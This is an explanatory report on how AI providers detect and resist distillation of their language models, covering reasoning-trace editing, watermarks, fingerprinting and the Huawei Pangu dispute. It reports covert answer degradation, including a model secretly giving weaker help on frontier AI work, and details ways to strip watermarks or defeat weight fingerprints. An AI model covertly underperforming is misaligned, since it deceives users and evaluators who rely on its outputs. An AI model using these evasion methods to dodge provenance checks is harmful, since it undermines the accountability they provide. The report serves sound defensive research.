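TraceGuard avoids the loss of accuracy by editing the teacher's output only after it is complete. It targets sentences where the reasoning changes direction or earlier steps are reconsidered. Earlier research had found that a few such sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on the final answer. Finding them properly takes a lot of computation, so TraceGuard instead deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright", up to a set limit. The final answer stays the same, and the provider doesn't need a proxy student or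 any further training of the teacher.

The student still gets the calculations, but fewer of the sentences in which the teacher flags a mistake or tries another approach. Removing up to 50 sentences from each trace reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 49.2 to 38.2 per cent, but removing up to ten made almost no difference. The researchers also removed random sentences, and concluded that the loss came from the missing thought anchors rather than from shorter traces.

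These results don't show that the method would stop a serious competitor. All the students had 3 billion weights or fewer, and on MATH even the heaviest deletion left Llama with about three-quarters of the accuracy it got from unaltered reasoning. A much more capable student might fill in the missing steps. Hartman and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fails when the teacher doesn't use those particular words.

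The deletions also make the reasoning harder for honest customers to follow. Someone checking a proof may see the reasoning suddenly change direction, with no sign that the model had found an error in its earlier attempt. TraceGuard is relevant mainly to providers that show the full reasoning rather than a summary.

Hartman and colleagues chose to alter only part of the text because smaller changes are harder to detect. They prove a version of this for random noise added to the scores from which the teacher calculates its next-token probabilities. If the noise has an expected squared size of σ² at each of k tokens, the expected difference between the altered and normal outputs is at most

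kσ²/2,

using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Changing 20 tokens instead of 200 therefore reduces the limit tenfold. The result doesn't apply directly to TraceGuard, which deletes whole sentences.

In their tests, TraceGuard kept the vocabulary and meaning of the reasoning much closer to the original than antidistillation sampling did. But a distiller usually has no original to compare against, and is more likely to notice that the model used to write "Wait" several times a page and now almost never does.

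### The advice to American companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised US companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillation attempts so that distillers would gain less from them. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice covers malicious requests identified with high confidence and that the agencies want providers not to tell the user. According to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, providers should inform legitimate researchers.

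The exception for researchers matters because safety testers may behave much like distillers, sending thousands of similar questions and often asking for the model's reasoning. If a provider secretly weakened the answers, an evaluator might conclude that a dangerous model was safe. But the exception only works if the provider can tell real researchers from distillers posing as them.

The high-confidence condition matters even more. TNW objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. In the earlier example of account screening, the detector wrongly flagged about 50,000 accounts. Suppose the provider used antidistillation sampling at its strongest setting on all of them, and each customer asked 100 questions as hard as those in MATH. Together they would receive about a million extra wrong answers.

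A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal or go elsewhere, but a customer who receives a subtly worse answer may unknowingly put it into working software or a medical report. Customers of a transfer station face this risk even when the detector correctly flags an account, because they may share that account with a distiller. A provider can limit the harm by altering the explanation but not the final answer, though this also gives the distiller correct answers to train on.

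### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had tried a similar form of secrecy three months before the agencies gave their advice. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card, a long safety document quoted by Willison (2026), said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, or 3 in every 10,000 requests.

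Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The hidden limits applied to other requests, but the reaction to them is the best available evidence of how customers respond to secretly weakened answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics included open-source developers, AI safety researchers and former employees. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted its detectors.

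*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a serious argument for secrecy. A visible refusal shows an attacker which prompts set off the detector, and a program can then reword a prompt until it gets through. A slightly worse answer reveals much less. But secrecy prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, so the provider loses a way to improve its detector and could widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. The essay also reports that safety researchers hesitated to use the model because they couldn't tell whether their own work would set off the limits.

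One reader commented that, after the change, a message told them Claude had switched to the weaker model while they were checking the mathematics in a published paper. The work was still good, and they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. This suggests that a covert change can go unnoticed by an honest expert, at least for a while. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should therefore give guarantees about what they do to a model while it is answering, and take these as seriously as their published rules for how it should behave.

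### Whether distillers would notice

Distillers have more reason than ordinary customers to look for altered answers. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Some checks are part of normal data cleaning, such as running generated code to see whether it works and comparing answers to mathematical problems with known solutions. If a provider gave wrong answers to 5 per cent of simple sums, a distiller who checked 100 answers would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding no errors.

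Subtle changes to essays, advice or grades are harder to check because there may be no single correct answer. One commenter on the LessWrong essay thought that Chinese laboratories would learn to recognise such changes within hours and treat them as refusals. Another replied that somebody who had never seen the model's full ability might not realise that anything was missing. Both could be right, since a distiller who has used the same model for months through several accounts can compare their answers, whereas a newcomer can't. A provider can vary its alterations so that a distiller who recognises one won't recognise them all, but it must then check that each variation is safe for customers it has flagged by mistake.

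Any method that depends on surprise is weaker once it is exposed. After the source code of Claude Code leaked, distillers knew to look for fake tools, and Thereallo's post revealed which characters carried the markers. The agencies' advice is public too. A cautious distiller who knows that some answers may be false would still have to check far more of the data, but this wouldn't give the provider any evidence of where the data went. To get that evidence, the provider has to record exactly what it sent to each account, including the alterations, or use a statistical watermark that can pass to a student model.

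By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting much larger effects from restricting access to Claude's reasoning than researchers had achieved by corrupting it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The figure can't include campaigns Anthropic has failed to recognise, and it measures how much distillers collected rather than how well their student models performed.

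Customers can see at least some of these restrictions. An Anthropic support page explains that editing the earlier part of a conversation can make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. When the API drops blocks of reasoning from such a conversation, it reports which ones to the developer. This can also affect honest customers, because Claude may generate considerably more text without the dropped reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but adds that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it.

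## Marking outputs so that a distilled model carries the mark

An output watermark can give the provider evidence of where a student model's training text came from, unlike answers altered only to spoil training. Customers get normal or nearly normal answers whose word choices follow a statistical pattern set by a secret key. A student trained on enough of this text repeats a faint version of the pattern, which the provider can test for.

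### How a secret key marks text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that many later studies start from. Before the teacher chooses each token, the provider's software hashes the key together with the last few tokens. The hash seeds a random number generator, which puts a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green" list and leaves the rest "red". The software adds a bonus to the teacher's score for every green token, and the teacher picks a token at random according to the adjusted scores. The green list changes from token to token because the preceding tokens change. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens in a text are green.

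Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, put a quarter of the vocabulary on each green list, based each list on the previous two tokens and set the bonus at 3. This multiplies a green token's weight in the draw by e³, or about 20. If the green tokens would normally have 25 per cent of the probability between them, they now have

(0.25 × 20) / (0.25 × 20 + 0.75),

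or about 87 per cent. The effect is much smaller when there is only one sensible choice. If the teacher is 99.9 per cent sure of a red token, as it might be after "2 + 2 =", the green tokens' share rises from 0.1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. Arithmetic and code therefore carry less of the mark than essays or conversation.

A large bonus also distorts the teacher's writing. Other schemes don't change the teacher's probabilities and use the key only to decide the random draw. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe one such scheme, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built into its Gemini chatbots. The software draws a pool of candidate tokens at their normal probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0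 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely to win as it was before. An investigator with the right key will find that the winners received more 1s than chance would produce.

### How a student picks up the mark

Suppose "glad" is green after the words "she felt", and "happy" is red. The teacher will write "she felt glad" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its text will learn the same preference. The student learns thousands of these small preferences without receiving the key that produced them or any sign that they have a common cause. Researchers call this transfer radioactivity, a term from earlier work on marked images.

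The student favours green tokens less strongly than the teacher does. Green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so training on marked text doesn't teach the student to favour green tokens after words that never appeared in that text. Some of the student's behaviour also comes from its earlier training and from unmarked data.

Sander and colleagues were the first to show that the remaining signal could be detected in language models. They had a version of Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned another Llama model, the student, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When only 5 per cent of the text was marked, a test with access to the student's next-token probabilities gave a p-value below 0.00001. The student's average score on standard tests hardly changed, so its developer would have had little reason to suspect a watermark.

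Running the watermark detector on the student's ordinary writing worked badly because many of the tokens followed contexts the student had never seen in marked text. With grey-box access, an investigator can feed the teacher's marked text into the suspect and record which token it would choose at each point. This tests the suspect in the contexts where it is most likely to have learned the watermark's preferences. With black-box access, the investigator must have the suspect generate new text and count only the tokens that follow contexts common in the teacher's marked text.

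The provider's records can make this evidence much stronger. In one set of tests, 5 per cent of the student's training data was marked. The p-value was typically about 2 in a million when the student had trained on only one in 1,000 of the texts in the provider's records, and it was below 10⁻³⁰ when the student had trained on one in ten. A provider that has identified the accounts behind a campaign can raise this proportion by checking only the replies sent to those accounts, which is another reason to keep the exact replies.

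### Counting green tokens

Xu, Robey and colleagues give a simple formula for the p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

Here n is the number of places at which the investigator records the suspect model's token, and g is the share of those tokens that are green. Each green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, which is also the share of green tokens expected from an innocent model. The formula applies when g is greater than γ, and exp(x) means e to the power x.

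Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the investigator records 10,000 tokens, of which 5,200 are green. The excess, g − γ, is 0.02, so 2n(g − γ)² = 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and p is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The formula is conservative by design. The exact probability of getting at least 5,200 heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses is about ten times smaller.

The formula squares the excess, so a faint mark takes a lot of text to detect. An excess of 0.01 would need 40,000 tokens to give the same p-value, and an excess of 0.002 would need a million.

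The investigator must count each context only once. If "well" is green after "as" and the suspect writes "as well" 500 times, all 500 green tokens come from one random assignment. Sander and colleagues therefore record every combination they score and skip repeats. They also skip contexts that appeared in the prompt, because prompts often contain marked text and an innocent model that copied phrases from them would appear to prefer green tokens.

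The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's choices are independent of the key. As with Carlini and colleagues' canary, the p-value is valid only if the provider drew the key at random before the test, and the provider must be able to prove this. Even if the provider runs the test honestly, a positive result shows only that marked text reached the suspect model, not how it got there.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

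An ordinary watermark favours every green token equally, whether or not a student is likely to learn the preference. The method that Xu, Robey and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 concentrates on the tokens that will affect the student most. Like antidistillation sampling, it uses a proxy student, but it aims to make the real student easier to recognise rather than less capable.

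Before the teacher writes a token, the software asks the proxy for its next-token probabilities. It then changes the teacher's score for each token t in proportion to

q_t(1[t in S] − L),

where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token and S is the green list. The term 1[t in S] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens.

Suppose the proxy gives one green token a probability of 50 per cent and another 1 per cent, and all the other tokens are red. L is then 0.51. The first green token gets 0.5 × 0.49, or 0.245, and the second gets 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.005. A red token with a probability of 30 per cent gets 0.3 × (−0.51), or −0.153. The method raises the likely green token's score 50 times as much as the unlikely one's, whereas an ordinary green list would raise both equally. The teacher is therefore less likely to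 write odd words.

The formula estimates how much training on a token would increase the proxy's preference for the green list. An exact calculation would require a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu, Robey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training can shift each token's score separately and with equal ease. They prove the assumption is true if only the proxy's last layer changes, but for ordinary training it is an approximation.

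Tests of the method used 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 8,192 conversations from OASST1 and 674 short programming tasks from MBPP. For the mathematics and conversations, the proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and the students were either the same model or a Llama model of similar size. The method generally gave lower p-values than an ordinary green list for the same quality of teacher output. In one comparison on GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the method and 0.09 with the green list.

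A p-value of 0.01 is weak ground for an accusation. A provider that tested 300 innocent models could expect up to three results at least that strong. If it then named those three developers without mentioning the other 297 tests, the evidence would look much stronger than it was. Such a result is a good reason to collect more text. If the same excess appeared in four times as many distinct contexts, the formula would give a p-value of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

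Xu, Robey and colleagues also trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest test, they had only black-box access, the student was a different model from the proxy, and they didn't use the student's exact training text. Antidistillation fingerprinting caught 55 per cent of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, compared with 24 per cent for the ordinary green list. With only 100 unmarked students, a false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent could have gone unnoticed.

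With the mark, the teacher solved only about two-thirds of the problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teacher, without a mark, scored 89 per cent on a corrected version of the test. The conditions were not identical, but few customers would accept a loss near that size. Xu, Robey and colleagues expect providers to mark only the traffic they suspect. Honest customers flagged by mistake would then get the worse answers, and a distiller who also used unflagged accounts would dilute the mark.

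### A secret association in the reasoning

Ma and colleagues use rewriting both to spoil training and to plant a mark that can be detected without counting tokens. A second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning and works in a statement of the form "trigger = target", with an arbitrary trigger and target. The provider marks 10 per cent of the reasoning traces this way. To test a suspect model, it sends prompts containing the trigger and checks whether the model replies with the target. The method resembles a backdoor fingerprint, except that the distiller unknowingly trains the mark into the student.

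The researchers tested three students with either five or 20 queries.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries (%) | Detected with 20 queries (%) | False alarms with 5 queries (%) | False alarms with 20 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary green-list watermark was undetectable in both Llama students, even with 20 queries. That comparison puts the watermark at a disadvantage, because a test that counts tokens may need tens of thousands of tokens.

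The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each comes from 100 sets of queries to a single model that had not been distilled, so they give little indication of how often other innocent models would produce the target by chance. A provider could solve this by using a hash to choose the target from a long list, as in Chain and Hash, and then calculating the probability of an accidental match.

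With the rewriting, the teacher's accuracy rose from 89 to 91 per cent. But the teacher had 7 billion weights and the model rewriting its answers had about 120 billion, so it could correct some of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model would have no better one to do the rewriting, and would have to pay for a second model to process the answers.

Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by paraphrasing the traces, by deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and by using a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. They could still detect it each time, and the students became worse at mathematics. These tests assumed that the distiller didn't know the secret text. Once a provider reveals a trigger in an accusation, the distiller can search the data for it and delete the affected traces, so the provider should keep other triggers in reserve.

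### Watermark Basins

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) presents a test that looks for a watermark's effect on a suspect model's weights but needs only black-box access to the model. The researchers first compared two students that started from the same model and trained on answers to the same problems, one on watermarked answers and the other on unmarked ones. Both students' weights moved in a similar direction as they learned mathematics, but those of the student trained on watermarked answers also moved slightly in a direction specific to the watermark's key.

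The researchers then altered the marked student's weights. A small step along the watermark's direction destroyed the signal, but much larger steps along the mathematics direction left it detectable. They call the region where the signal survives a "watermark basin". They mapped it for only one student and one key, so it is more an illustration than a general result.

A black-box investigator can't see the suspect's weights and has to estimate the direction from its text. The investigator takes a small unmarked model, called the probe, and calculates how its weights would have to change to make one of the suspect's answers more probable. This list of changes is a gradient, and averaging the gradients of many answers gives a single direction. The investigator then does the same for answers the teacher marked with the real key, and for answers it marked with each of many decoy keys, which the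 provider never uses to serve customers.

These directions look very similar at first because all the text is worked mathematics in much the same format. To remove what they share, Chang and colleagues collected answers from 43 unrelated public models, found the 100 directions in which their gradients varied most, and subtracted the components along those directions from every gradient. If the suspect trained on marked text, what remains should be closer to the real key's direction than to the decoys' directions.

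The investigator ranks the keys by similarity to the suspect and uses Chen and Du's formula for the p-value, with decoy keys in place of innocent control models. The lowest possible p-value is one divided by the total number of keys, so reaching 0.001 requires 999 decoys, and the real key must rank above all of them. Decoy keys take much less computation than control models because nobody has to train a student for each one. Each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 450 hours for 1,000 keys, and the provider can reuse the results for every suspect.

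The p-value is fair on average because the provider draws the real key in the same way as the decoys, but a particular key can still flag too many innocent models. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a typical key flagged 4.3 per cent of the innocent cases, each a public model at one of three sampling settings. The worst of 1,000 keys flagged between 23 and 26 per cent, whereas chance alone would explain a rate of up to about 13.5 per cent for the worst key. A provider should therefore measure its own key's false-positive rate on innocent models before accusing anyone.

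Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students, from 24 starting models, for each of three lengths of watermark context. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the new test detected 79 per cent of the students with the shortest context, compared with 29 per cent for Sander and colleagues' black-box test. With the longest context, the new test detected 45 per cent and the older one 1.3 per cent. The older test does worse with a longer context because a particular series of words seldom recurs, whereas the new one combines evidence from the whole text.

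The paper argues that the students the test misses are mostly those that failed to learn the task, so avoiding detection means giving up the benefit of distillation. The results broadly support this, but one of the exceptions is important. In the runs with the longest context, students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 per cent of school mathematics problems, but the test detected only 24 per cent of these students. The new test was also not always better than the older one. Students based on Gemma-2-2B learned very little mathematics, yet with the shortest context the older test detected 88 per cent of them and the new one detected 7 per cent.

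The investigator also has to test a suspect model on the subjects it was trained on, because a negative result on other subjects is almost worthless. With the shortest context and a threshold of 1 per cent, questions from the collection the students had trained on exposed all of them. Another set of competition problems exposed 74 per cent, school problems 14 per cent, and programming questions 5 per cent. The provider's logs show which subjects a campaign concentrated on, so the investigator can use them to choose the questions.

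### Weakening the mark before training

A distiller can dilute the mark by mixing in other data. At a threshold of 1 per cent and with the longest context, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was marked. It caught more than nine in ten students only when about 75 per cent was marked. Sander and colleagues got a strong result with only 5 per cent marked, but they had the student's next-token probabilities, a watermark that heavily altered the teacher's word choices, and far more training text.

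Training on outputs from several teachers can also weaken the marks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two sources, one with a green-list watermark and the other with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green-list mark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and for SynthID-Text from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. In the extreme case where one teacher's green list was the other's red list, the two marks cancelled out. Adding more teachers made the marks harder to detect without making the student worse. A developer who combines outputs from several companies to get a broader range of skills could therefore hide all the companies' watermarks unintentionally.

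Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the teacher chooses its words, also weakens the mark. At a low temperature, the teacher nearly always writes its most likely token, so the key has less influence on the choice. Chang and colleagues sampled the teacher at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5. With the shortest context and a threshold of 1 per cent, the older test's detection rate fell from 43 to 7 per cent at the lower temperature, while the new test still detected every student. With the longest context, the new test's rate fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

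Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training is more effective at removing the mark. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing weakened strong marks but did not always erase them. Paraphrasing guided by an estimate of which words the watermark favoured removed them completely. Both methods made the student worse, and ordinary paraphrasing lowered its score on a conversation test by 15 to 32 per cent.

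Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that student models did better on school mathematics after training on paraphrased reasoning, scoring more than 77 per cent instead of 68 or 69. They used a Qwen model to paraphrase the reasoning and discarded traces with wrong answers, which may explain the difference. Light paraphrasing left the mark detectable in most students, but moderate paraphrasing hid it almost completely from both black-box tests.

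An investigator who obtained the paraphrased training data could still often detect the mark. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a test using that data and the student's next-token probabilities detected the mark in between 87 and 100 per cent of the students trained on moderately paraphrased text. With only the teacher's original answers, the same test detected it in about half. Most of these tests also failed when the paraphrasing was heavier.

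### Changing the student afterwards

Chang and colleagues also altered student models that had already learned the mark. The table shows the share of these models that the new test still detected at a 1 per cent threshold, and how each change affected their accuracy on school mathematics.

| Change to the student | Detected, shortest context (%) | Detected, longest context (%) | Change in accuracy |
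|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | None |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 100 | 99 | Less than 2 points either way |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (simplest method) | 59 | 25 | Down 20 to 25 points |
| Pruning 10% of the weights | 100 | 94 | Up 6 to 7 points |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | 71 | 26 | Down 33 to 42 points |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 100 | 93 | Up 1 to 2 points |
| Further training on mathematics in eight languages | 16 | 4 | Up 6 to 7 points |
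| Further training on code and science | 1 | 1 | Up 2 to 5 points |

Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero to reduce the computing needed to run a model. Like quantisation, it hid the mark only when it went far enough to ruin the student. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the mark, but the runs were small and changed the weights less than a tenth as much as further training on examples did. A laboratory that spent months on reinforcement learning would change its model far more, and these experiments can't show whether the mark would survive that.

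The mark is much more vulnerable to further training on unmarked examples. About 1,900 examples of reasoning about code and science were enough to hide it from the black-box test, and the students' mathematics improved. A developer might well do this training just to make a better product.

The paper maintains that the mark survives in the weights after this training, because a test with the student's next-token probabilities still detected it on the exact text the student had trained on. The paper's appendix acknowledges that this result shows the student still remembers the text, and does not prove that the watermark survives. On new text, the same test's detection rate fell by between 41 and 87 percentage points. An investigator who has only the teacher and the suspect may therefore find nothing, even with access to the suspect's weights.

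Pan and colleagues found another way to remove the mark after training. They estimated the preferences the student had learned from the watermark and counteracted them as it wrote. This raised the p-values to about 0.01 or higher in every case they tested and lowered the student's scores by less than 5 per cent at worst. The method works because these preferences depend on only a few preceding words, while useful knowledge depends on much more of the text. The students were small and somewhat old models, but the method needed no access to the provider's key or detector.

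As with backdoor fingerprints, a distilled model can lose the mark in many ways, so failing to detect it is poor evidence that the model was not trained on the marked outputs. This does not weaken the evidence when the mark is detected.

### Watermarks in commercial models

Some companies now watermark their models' text for reasons unrelated to distillation. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says it is adding watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act, and does not mention distillation. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers in the European market to mark AI-generated content, and around 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a key and the few preceding words to choose between suitable next words.

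Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched from 2 August onwards carry the mark from the start, and lists many earlier models that now carry it too. The mark also appears when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This could help detect distillation through cloud hosts, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic, because the text would carry the mark even if nobody had noticed the distillation.

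The mark may fail to identify a distilled student for three reasons. Answers collected before Anthropic introduced the mark don't carry it, including those from the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the mark, yet coding was one of the main skills those campaigns targeted. In six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the mark may also be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or two related settings.

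It is also unclear whether a student would learn this watermark well enough to be detected. Pan and colleagues could not detect SynthID-Text in students when the choice of each token depended on the previous two, even with a million tokens of the student's text and no attempt to remove the watermark. Chang and colleagues' newer test detected 78 per cent of students with SynthID-Text at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and the longest context, but those students had learned mathematics entirely from marked text, which is a favourable case. Neither of Anthropic's pages reports a test on a student model.

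*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta that is meant both to identify AI-written text and to pass to student models trained on that text. It was the default watermark in the Watermark Basins experiments. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor designed to work better with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. The new version keeps the replacement tokens marked without slowing the model down. In tests on 100-token answers, it detected between 8 and 22 percentage points more of them than TextSeal did. The tests did not measure how well it identifies students trained on marked text.

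Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, so finding it in a student would not identify the account that collected the answers. A provider could use a separate key for suspected accounts. A match with that key would link the student to a much smaller body of text. With one key for everyone, marked text will also reach developers who never use Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry the mark even if someone used Claude only to translate or tidy it. Anthropic expects text that Claude has only lightly edited to contain too little of the mark to detect, but a translation carries it throughout.

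Anthropic currently offers its watermark detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and plans to widen access. Wider access could also help distillers, who could check whether paraphrasing had removed the mark. The detector examines pieces of text, which is not enough for the more sensitive tests of a student model. Chang and colleagues' method would require Claude to answer hundreds of prompts under each of 999 decoy keys, which only Anthropic can make it do. An outside expert could repeat the ranking, but would have to rely on the accuser to supply the text.

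## Testing a suspect model that carries no planted mark

An owner who planted no mark, or whose mark is no longer detectable, can still compare the suspect model with the original. If the suspect's weights are available, the investigator can compare the two models' weights or their internal calculations. These tests detect copies well but distilled students poorly. An investigator who can only query the suspect has to compare the models' behaviour, which is weaker evidence but can also reveal distillation.

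### Comparing internal representations

When a model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare the representations that two models form of the same 200 statements, usually at the 18th layer. The lists can't be compared number by number, because the models may have lists of different lengths or hold the same information in a different order. REEF therefore makes a table for each model that records how similar each pair of statements looks to it, and then compares the tables. If K and L are the two tables after centring (subtracting the averages), the score is

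CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where CKA stands for centred kernel alignment and each sum covers every pair of statements. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose each model represents each of three statements with a single number. If one model gives 1, 1 and −2 and the other gives 1, 2 and −3, the score is 0.96, because both give the third statement a number far from the other two. A model that gives 1, −1 and 0 would score 0 against the first model.

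Fine-tuned and quantised versions of Llama 2-7B scored 0.997 on average against the original, and unrelated models scored 0.22. Llemma, the heavily retrained descendant of Llama 2, still scored 0.996. Versions of Llama 2 that other developers had pruned to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights scored about 0.93 or more. A model made by averaging the weights of three others scored between 0.94 and 0.96 against each parent. The three scores for FuseChat, another merged model, look like a copying error, because they match three of the scores for pruned Llama models in the same table to four decimal places.

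CKA also has a bias that can make unrelated models look alike. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that the score depends on the number of statements, n, and the length of each representation, d. For two sets of random numbers, the score is about d/(n + d), which is 0.95 with 200 statements and 4,096 numbers for each. The bias comes from the diagonal of each table, which compares every statement with itself and so contains large values in any model. Real representations are much less random, which is why unrelated models scored only about 0.2 in the REEF tests, but a fixed threshold could still mislead an investigator who used fewer statements or a larger model. Setting the diagonals to zero and adjusting the formula corrects the bias.

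REEF did less well in an independent test. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to look for the parents of 22 models among 19 candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the models and in the top three for 21. It is therefore good at narrowing down a list, but the highest-scoring candidate is not always the parent.

A thief can't lower the score by reordering the numbers in a representation, rotating them or multiplying them all by the same amount. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves this, but notes that the protection doesn't generally extend to stretching each number by a different amount or to more complicated mixing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried training a copy to push its representations away from the original's, and this ruined the model. Nobody has tested REEF on a copy that was given as much further training as the original received. That much training would cancel most of the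 savings from stealing the model.

### Comparing the spread of the weights

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler test that doesn't require running the model. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which controls how much each word draws on the others and contains four tables of weights called query, key, value and output. For both the suspect model and the original, the investigator calculates the standard deviation (spread) of the numbers in each table at every layer. This gives four curves per model, which show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The investigator rescales each curve to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates its correlation with the matching curve from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, the investigator stretches its curves to the length of the other's.

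The curves hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1-70B to make one of its Nemotron models. They also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Yoon and colleagues warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights.

A thief who knows about this test can defeat it without any training. Attention multiplies the results of the query and key tables together, so doubling every query weight in a layer and halving every key weight leaves the model's answers the same, but doubles the standard deviation of the query weights and halves that of the key weights. By choosing a different factor for each layer, the thief can give the curves almost any shape. The same rescaling works on the value and output tables. Yoon and colleagues describe their method as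 robust to rescaling, but that is true only if every layer is rescaled by the same factor. REEF would not be affected, because each layer still outputs the same representations.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

This method became well known through an accusation against Huawei. Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* that the company released Pangu Pro MoE as an open-source model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper on GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training its model from scratch. Upcycling means copying parts of an ordinary model to make the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, then training the new model further.

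The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for the key tables, 0.939 for the value tables and 0.973 for the output tables, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and the Qwen models had correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 with one another. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had very similar curves for their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Pangu's tokenizer was different, which Yoon and colleagues could explain only by guessing how Huawei might have replaced it.

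Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It said Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged that some basic components used code from other open-source models, and said it had followed the licences and kept the copyright notices.

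zhangxinyue (2025) reports in the Chinese outlet TMTPost that one of these notices read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", and that the accuser had cited it as evidence. The notice shows that Huawei used Qwen's code, but it is very little evidence that Huawei copied the weights, since a developer can reuse the code that defines a model and still train it from random weights.

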